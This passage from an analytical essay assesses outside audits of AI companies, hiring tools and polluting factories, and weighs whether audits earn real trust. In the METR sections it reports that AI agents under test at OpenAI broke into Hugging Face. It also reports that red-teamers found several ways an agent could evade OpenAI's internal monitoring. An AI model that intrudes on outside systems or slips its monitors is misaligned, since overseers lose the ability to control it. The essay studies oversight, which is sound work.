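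An employer that stops using its tool also no longer appears in the records, as with the one that dropped such software for New York jobs. Its applicants may be better or worse off. No law requires employers to publish how biased their human recruiters are, and the Amsterdam caseworkers who took over from Smart Check were also biased.

The European reports have a similar limit. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping their users safe. A platform can move from "negative" to "positive" by writing a better procedure, even if the number of children who see harmful material stays the same.

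To learn whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, researchers would need hiring outcomes from before and after July 2023, both in New York and in a similar city without such a law. They would also need to know which employers used the software, which employers may keep to themselves. They could instead send matched fictitious applications to employers in both cities and compare how often each demographic group gets a reply. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect people at work, but its title refers to employees, so the study may not cover applicants whom a tool rejected.

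## What outside reviews at leading AI companies have shown

Companies that build the most capable AI models mostly admit outside reviewers by private agreement, because the laws that would require them to do so are very new or cover only part of what they do. The company and the reviewer agree on what the reviewer may see, for how long, and what the company may remove from the published text. Those terms limit which problems the reviewer can find and how much of the evidence others can check.

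The fullest public record comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR studies whether developers of the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) are on track to lose control of them. It has been wary of calling itself an auditor, and wrote in an early note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Its later reviews nevertheless fit the broad definition of a third-party audit.

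### What the companies agreed to

A redaction right lets a company remove material from a review, usually because the material is confidential. An editing right lets it reword the text, and a veto lets it stop publication. METR accepted each of these rights at some point in 2026.

In February and March, METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies approved which non-public evidence the report could include, but METR says they had no editorial control. In September, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. This time, Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR then signed off on the final text.

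| Review | Time and access | Payment | Company's control | What reached the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026; internal models with their written reasoning, non-public evidence | None | Approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose | Report that notes any important redactions |
| Anthropic's February risk report, section on automated research (May) | The report and extra non-public material | None | Anthropic chose what evidence its own report disclosed | Two versions of the review; much of the underlying evidence stayed private |
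| OpenAI and Hugging Face incident (August) | Six days on site; over 1,000 transcripts | None, but about $400,000 in free use of models | Could redact non-public information | Report with at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | 10 business days with the model; 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview | None | Could edit the text | Agreed summary |
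| Anthropic's August risk report, section on misalignment (October) | The internal version of the report only | None | Could redact or veto | Whole review, with no redactions |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic (November) | 12 August to 29 October; internal data, about 15 interviews | None, but free use of models | Could redact non-public information and decline requests | Main conclusions; Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

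Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, over which it had the most power, but removed a great deal from the review two weeks later, when it had only a right to redact. This is probably because the October reviewers had read one document, while the November team had spent weeks with the company's internal data and could have revealed far more confidential information. It's also hard to judge the effect of a veto from published reviews, since the table would not include a review that a company had vetoed.

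### Agreeing with the conclusion, disputing the evidence

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Reviewing these reports is mostly verification, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, because the reviewer checks an argument that Anthropic has made.

In May 2026 METR published its review of a section of Anthropic's February report. In that section, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff about their use of the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and people tend to answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research,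 with some of the same dangers, before it could do the research alone.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence from its own tests of the model and from the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. That lack of reports is weak evidence about Anthropic, which might keep such automation quiet, but better evidence about the model's other users, who had less reason to hide it.

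The review seems to have had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to its criticism. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and survey data, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold them. A miscounted answer is a small mistake, but readers who had only Anthropic's summary of the survey could hardly have caught it.

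The October review dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

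The reviewers based some of their criticism on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable a picture of the monitoring, and outsiders still cannot check the examples themselves.

A third disagreement followed in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

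The dispute seems to be about whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In its public report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

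Anthropic's sentence accurately described its central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Still, few readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would guess that the estimate was 1.97. METR could point this out only because it had read both versions.

In all three reviews, METR criticised the evidence but accepted that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would have said the same if the risk really was low, but so could one that quarrels over details and then gives the company the verdict it wants. Researchers could count the cases that the sepsis models missed, but outcomes help much less here because a year without a catastrophe is compatible with a risk of one in a thousand or one in ten.

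### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The November assessment came out of a much closer arrangement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to do this with METR. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators. Its stated aim is for the evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

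METR's own work at Anthropic had started on 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for a little over eleven weeks. METR's reviewers saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 staff. Brinsa adds that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The reviewers therefore had deep access to records and staff, but no white-box access to a model.

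The team wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the change was due to AI. One of its measures was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR's main estimate of the acceleration from the index was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An acceleration of 1.9 means, for example, that an index that had been gaining 10 points a year began gaining 19. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for a stretch before October 2025, the earlier rate used in the comparison is too low and the estimate overstates the acceleration.

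Most of the team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. A speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up, and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, which is described along with its alternatives, but most of the rest is hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast the company's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This leaves readers little basis for disputing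 the 80 per cent figure, for example.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged in a post that they made METR's work harder to check (Brinsa, citing the Associated Press). The argument for the redactions isn't obviously a pretext. If faster AI research is one of the dangers under review, publishing a guide to it could add to the danger. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and information can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing to the company.

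METR still had sole control over its methods and conclusions. It could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could tell where information was missing and roughly how much. However, METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

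### Whether deeper access is worth the secrecy

When a company shows its reviewers more, more of what they learn is likely to be confidential, so deeper access can produce a better-informed verdict that the public is less able to check. The public has to take the verdict of METR's review at Anthropic largely on trust because figures were redacted, though it would never have seen those figures without the review either.

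A rough calculation shows when that is a good bargain. Suppose a reviewer who sees only a company's documents finds a serious problem 30 per cent of the time and can publish everything. A reviewer inside the company finds it 80 per cent of the time but can publish only a verdict. Let *t* be the chance that the inside reviewer states a bad verdict plainly enough for the public to understand it. The public then learns of the problem more often from the inside reviewer if

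0.8 × *t* > 0.3, or *t* > 0.375

With these invented numbers, deep access is better for the public unless caution or company pressure suppresses more than about 60 per cent of bad verdicts, so it can be better even when reviewers soften many of them. But nobody outside can measure *t*, and a reviewer who softened every bad verdict would publish the same reassuring reports as one who had found nothing.

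Control over a review's scope may be a more serious problem than redaction, because it can prevent a finding rather than hide the evidence for one. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was able to tell the public that the check had been dropped, which is some safeguard, but it cannot say what the check would have found.

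### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running the tests itself but learned of the breach about a week late. A company can evidently have complete access to a system and still miss a serious failure for days if nobody checks the right records.

OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The three addressed seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. They spent six days on site instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clear up questions about its data and once to supply a fuller set of records after the team pointed out gaps.

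The agreed scope left out OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so the inquiry was ill-suited to explaining the week's delay. The redactions appear to have been much lighter than those at Anthropic. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR stated that, apart from these quotations and any removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

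In a footnote, METR wrote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it was aware a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledged that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR added that it still stood by its substantive claims and conclusions, and praised OpenAI for sharing data and answering questions.

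An organisation trying to conceal its bias would be unlikely to have published the footnote, and METR's concern about future incidents is reasonable, since OpenAI had no duty to invite anyone. But readers cannot tell which judgement calls changed, or by how much. METR's own disclosure is therefore a reason to set *t* below 1 in the calculation above.

In another exercise at OpenAI, two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. The researchers also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected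 systems in use, but that METR has not verified this. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

This is probably the clearest recorded benefit of outside review. The reviewers had a specific question and enough access to test for weaknesses, and anyone at OpenAI could confirm a weakness by repeating the test. A judgement that catastrophic risk is "low" cannot be confirmed this way.

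Reviewers also need employees who will talk to them. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. Whichever account is right, employees at other companies may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator, and interviews were among METR's main sources at Anthropic.

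### Is METR independent?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison and answers the title's question with a flat no. The essay makes four main objections.

The first concerns friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

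Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has told the press that it employs about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands.

METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which are the companies' main product. Gyges also traces donations linking METR to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient once funded the organisation from which METR separated, and later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme gave METR ten million dollars. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

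Finally, METR has no authority. It knows that Anthropic can end its access at any time, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisor away.

METR's published policies partly address concerns about its independence. METR relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies, and cannot accept donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest. During the Anthropic assessment, for instance, one team member had been discussing a job with the company, received an offer, and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who did not have the same conflict reviewed that person's work.

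The ban on donations from employees does not cover investors, so it does not address the chain that Gyges describes. It is hard to say how much that chain matters. Money that has passed through two other organisations gives Anthropic no obvious leverage, though the people at each end may well share a worldview. Free model access is a more direct benefit. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in a single investigation at OpenAI, but this access would be a poor bribe because it mainly let METR examine more of OpenAI's records.

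Anthropic's October terms set a standard of independence under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the equity and financial parts of this standard. Operational dependence is harder to avoid, because a group that evaluates frontier models can do little without the companies' models, data and invitations. METR has noted that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access.

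Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

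That defence is fair on expertise, because someone who had never trained a large model would probably have struggled to interpret Anthropic's internal measures. But it doesn't address the worry about friendship, and a tie still exists after it has been disclosed.

Gyges's objection about authority has the most evidence behind it. It is on record that Anthropic could decline METR's requests, dropped a planned check, and decided alone what to redact. The idea that METR won't criticise its friends fits the record less well, given the public disagreements in May, October and November, though outsiders can't tell whether a friendship softened a sentence. As for size, two and a half people answered one question in eleven weeks, with wide error margins. They could not have watched the whole company, as a bank's supervisors are supposed to.

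### Proposals for stronger audits

Brundage and colleagues published their auditing proposal in January 2026 through the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. They want each audit to carry one of four "AI Assurance Levels" so readers know how much confidence it justifies.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with fairly limited access, similar to the better outside reviews that companies already allow. Levels 2 and 3 progressively widen the access and scope, and rely less on what the company tells the auditor. Level 4 is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced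 of them. The highest levels still need technical work.

METR's assessment at Anthropic went beyond a basic level 1 audit in its length and its access to staff and internal data. But it fell well short of level 4, because METR worked largely from figures that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could narrow the question being assessed. A scale of this kind would at least keep news reports from describing both a ten-day review of a model and an eleven-week assessment at a company as "independent evaluation" without distinguishing them.

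The levels describe how sure the auditor can be, but even a level 4 auditor would have to keep many details confidential, so the public would still depend on the auditor's word. Public rules on who may act as an auditor would help, and California has begun to write some.

The companies' position is more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats outside assessment in its report mainly as a supplement to a developer's internal testing. This view has some merit, because the developer knows its systems best and can test them continuously, and each outsider with access to confidential material is another possible leak. But a developer that can choose, narrow or decline outside assessment is least likely to use it where it would rather not know the answer. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI,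 made a similar complaint to Curi about the voluntary measures of September 2026, saying that they are good but rest only on the companies' goodwill.

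## Whether audits earn trust or only its appearance

Most auditors depend for work on the companies they examine, and many also depend on them for pay. It is hard to tell from AI audits whether this makes their reports less honest, because usually nobody else has measured the same thing. The best evidence comes from Indian factories, where researchers could send a second team to repeat the auditors' measurements.

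### A field experiment on pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and report the readings to the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper. Auditors need relevant degrees and must renew their certification every two years, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify firms that file inaccurate reports.

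Working with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, chose about half of 473 plants at random and changed the system for them in four ways:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- **Payment:** A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit (about $900). Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000.
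- **Rechecks:** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within two weeks.
- **Accuracy bonus:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To compare the two systems, the colleges also rechecked some plants audited under the old rules. The auditors of those plants did not know their work might be rechecked. Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, so at least 29 per cent of passes were false. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. The low price of an audit suggests that some auditors had taken no measurements.

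The new system cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more truthfully at plants they were assigned to than at plants that hired them, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain the improvement. The old system's requirements for degrees, certification and rotation had not been enough to ensure truthful reports. California's new register of AI auditors relies partly on similar safeguards and may have the same weakness.

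The experiment suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor, but it cannot show how much because Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together. They argue that each change needs the others. A plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose. If rechecks were the only change, plants would still hire their auditors, so auditors would still have a reason to be known as lenient. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the measurements.

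Rechecks can be powerful even when they are fairly rare. If each plant has a 20 per cent chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsifies readings at ten plants faces at least one recheck with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Credit ratings offer more direct evidence about payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Although the study was not a randomised experiment, it did not involve rechecks or bonuses.

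### Two certificates that failed

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the US energy company Enron until shortly before it collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen could have lost more than its audit fee by challenging the accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

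In the second case, the main problem was what the certifier checked. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed the company to sell its implants across the EU. According to the EU Court of Justice in *Schmitt* (2017), the certifier visited the factory eight times in ten years, always with advance notice, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The court held that certifiers had to act on signs of a problem but had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, so a certifier could follow the rules without learning what was in the implants.

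Enron and PIP are famous because they failed so badly, which means they don't show how often audits fail. The Gujarat study is more useful for estimating that, because the researchers rechecked audits that nobody had singled out as scandalous.

### Whether a label makes people trust AI

Few people will read an audit report, so several research teams have tested certification labels, which reduce the result to a recognisable mark. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 people in Switzerland how much they would trust an AI system before and after learning that it had a label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 for uses such as medical diagnosis and hiring, and from 67 to 73 for uses such as music recommendations. Because everyone rated the same system twice, some people may have guessed what result the researchers expected.

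de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by comparing separate groups. Their largest experiment asked 846 people, mostly in the UK, about fictional systems that assessed job applications or recommended music. A label raised trust by roughly 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, and its effect was about the same for both systems. In an earlier experiment with 232 people, recruited through social media and direct messages, the same label had raised trust by 2 to 2.6 points. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, since the researchers had requested a representative sample for the larger experiment.

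Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI, although trust did increase among people who trusted the issuing institution. Consumers seem to prefer non-profit certifiers to commercial ones, according to *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (2024). *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses a theory that labels work best for systems people find moderately trustworthy and do little for those they already trust or strongly distrust.

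A label's wording can also affect how people feel about a system without affecting their judgement of what it does. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem more benevolent but did not significantly change people's judgements about specific driving scenarios. The finding fits Annette Baier's point about the alarm clock, since a car's software has no goodwill to trust.

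### Whether people can tell a strong audit from a weak one

A label should raise trust only as much as the audit behind it justifies. Let *g* be the share of systems that are sound, *a* the chance that a sound system passes the audit, and *b* the chance that a faulty one passes. The share of labelled systems that are sound is then

P(sound | label) = *ga* / [*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*]

Suppose half of all systems are sound, and any audit passes and labels 90 per cent of the sound ones. If a rigorous audit also passes 10 per cent of the faulty systems, 90 per cent of the systems it labels are sound. If a weak audit passes 80 per cent of the faulty ones, only 53 per cent of the systems it labels are sound, so customers learn almost nothing from the label. If customers trust both labels equally, the weak auditor gives its clients the same commercial benefit for less work.

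Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, came closest to testing whether customers notice the difference. They asked 520 people to imagine investing up to €100,000 of an inheritance through a bank's adviser. One group had an AI adviser with no quality label. A second had an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a name well known in Germany for car inspections, and a third had one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The fourth had a certified human adviser.

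| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt they understood the adviser (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no label | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified by TÜV | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

People trusted the three AI advisers about equally, and the differences in investment between them were not statistically significant. Given the spread of the answers, the true effect could be anything from about €3,000 less invested with the verified adviser than with the unlabelled one to about €12,000 more, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The only clear difference among the AI groups was that people felt they understood the verified adviser better than the unlabelled one, although few could have followed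 the proof.

The experiment did not cleanly compare strong audits with weak ones. The texts included warnings that the TÜV certificate did not ensure correct results and that the proof did not ensure proper processes. A reasonable person might have thought these limits about equally serious. Even so, an explicit guarantee of correct functioning made strikingly little difference.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Trust rose with the grade, and people rated products without a label about the same as those with a medium grade. A graded label therefore gives customers more information than a simple pass, provided that the grade is right. But a careless auditor can give the top grade to a product that doesn't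 deserve it.

Extra words on a label can have a similar effect. In their experiment with 232 people, de Almeida and colleagues compared a plain label with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust by a further 0.4 to 0.6 points, although nobody had told participants that the audit behind it was stricter. Participants may have inferred from the list that someone had checked all seven principles, which would be sensible if labels were accurate.

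The same researchers found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. This could encourage companies to get labels without improving their systems. A developer with a sound product but no label would lose customers to labelled competitors, and its quickest remedy would be to get the cheapest label that customers accept.

People can think critically about audits. In interviews with 12 people, Scharowski and colleagues heard that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they certify, and that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Interviewees also wanted to know who had set the criteria and who awarded the label. Only two of the 12 thought that the criterion "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. The problem may be that a small label on a website provides none of this information, and most customers won't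 spend long looking for it.

Using a system can correct a mistaken first impression. In the investment experiment, news that the adviser had made or lost money affected trust much more than the label had. OwnYourAI's summary of *Certified But Imperfect* describes a similar result from 644 people who used an AI to identify bacterial contamination. Certification made them more trusting and less vigilant at first, but after using the system, they were influenced most by its reliability. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified.

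This correction happens only if people can see the failures. An investor can see a loss, but the nurse cannot tell whether the lender was wrong to refuse her. Labels may therefore mislead people longest when a system's faults are hidden, which is also when people most need an audit.

These studies asked mostly about imaginary products, and none gave people two identical labels backed by audits of clearly different quality. Researchers could show two groups the same label, telling one that the developer chose the auditor, who spent a week reading documents, and the other that a regulator chose the auditor, who tested the system for three months. Equal trust in both groups would be much better evidence that an audit can create trust whatever its quality.

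### The audit-washing argument

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often become comforting rituals. Auditors check whether an organisation has procedures for controlling itself, and the organisation learns to produce the right paperwork, but its actual work may get little attention. Goodman and Trehu raise a similar worry about AI in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022), arguing that poor audits are meaningless at best, and at worst distract from or even excuse the harms they should expose, according to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices*.

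The argument has four steps:

1. The client, or a law that suits the client, gives the audit a narrow scope.
2. No agreed standard determines what counts as a pass.
3. The company advertises the result, and people trust it more.
4. Pressure for stronger rules fades because the problem seems solved.

There is good evidence that audits are often narrow in scope. New York City's hiring law requires little more than a table of ratios, Meta's contract excluded legal interpretation from its auditor's work, and Anthropic dropped one of METR's planned checks. In New York, however, the scope is narrow mainly because of the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, says the law appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people. None of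 this proves an intention to deceive, since a short list of tests is also cheaper and easier to write into a contract.

The lack of standards is also well documented. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* reports no consensus on how to perform an audit, which leaves quality uneven and exposes auditors to legal claims for false assurance. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 publications on audits that cover how a model works with other software and with people, not just the model itself. About two-thirds proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one. Citing earlier work by Birhane and colleagues, they add that what people call AI audits often lack independent oversight.

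Standards may matter less than the argument suggests. Gujarat's pollution limits were exact numbers, and auditors reported false readings just below them. A clear standard makes cheating easier to prove, because a dishonest auditor has to lie instead of writing something vague but defensible, but the lie can be proven only if someone takes a second measurement.

The evidence on whether companies advertise their audits is mixed. Some vendors in New York claimed that an audit had shown their tools to be free of bias, and the label experiments suggest that such claims can work. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) warns that outsiders can hardly verify claims that a product has been audited. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) adds that AI companies may be tempted to overstate how well and how responsibly their systems work, which is easier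 when outsiders have little access. But many employers in New York seem to have kept their audits private. A company will advertise an audit only if it expects the result to look good and customers to care.

The claim that weak audits reduce the pressure for stronger rules is the most important part of the argument and has the least evidence behind it. The label experiments by Scharowski, de Almeida, Tausch and their colleagues measured trust and willingness to use or invest, but not support for regulation, which would be easy to add as a question. Events so far do not clearly fit the claim either. New York's weak enforcement led to a critical state review, then to a new commissioner with a larger budget. Illinois and California passed their own audit laws in 2026, three years after New York's took effect. In Gujarat, the regulator thought the audit reports too unreliable to use much, but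 it kept inspecting and punishing plants.

Stronger rules might still have come sooner without the weak ones. New York City passed its law in 2021, and five years later the audit it requires still has no pass mark. A fair reading is that narrow and unclear audits are common, that companies sometimes profit from them, and that nobody knows whether they delay better laws. Even if they don't, weak audits can harm customers who trust a faulty system because of its label.

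### Replies in defence of weak audits

Defenders can reply that a weak audit is a start, because it trains auditors, creates records and gives critics something to examine. New York's law made employers publish their ratios, which allowed researchers to show that some were meaningless. The European reports showed how platforms define vague duties.

The Gujarat experiment only partly supports this reply. Auditors reported far more accurately within two years of the change in incentives, which suggests that they already had most of the necessary skills. But under the old system, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and 13 years of experience had not made the reports reliable by the time the experiment began.

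A stronger reply is that audits have changed what companies do. IBM, Microsoft and Face++ improved their software after *Gender Shades* named them. According to the AI Now Institute, public audits of this kind also helped mobilise campaigns against harmful AI, and the policy activity that followed created business for a new audit industry. But the companies had not invited Buolamwini and Gebru, and could not limit the study's scope or stop its publication. The study's success is a good argument for protecting outside researchers, but it is weak evidence about audits that a company commissions.

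The best reply is that better rules can fix the incentives, as Gujarat shows. Several proposals for AI would change who controls the auditor or the standard. In a Harvard law journal, Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing to argue for mandatory audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under government oversight. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that standards written by the industry lack credibility and undermine other efforts, and they propose boards to oversee auditing standards.

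Insurers and investors could also demand audits, as AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, suggests in Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. An insurer that must pay when an AI system fails has a reason to want an accurate report, much like the investors who pay for credit ratings. But that reason extends only to losses it insures. If the lender's model wrongly refuses the nurse, the insurer loses nothing unless she sues and wins, so it might never ask an auditor to look at postcodes.

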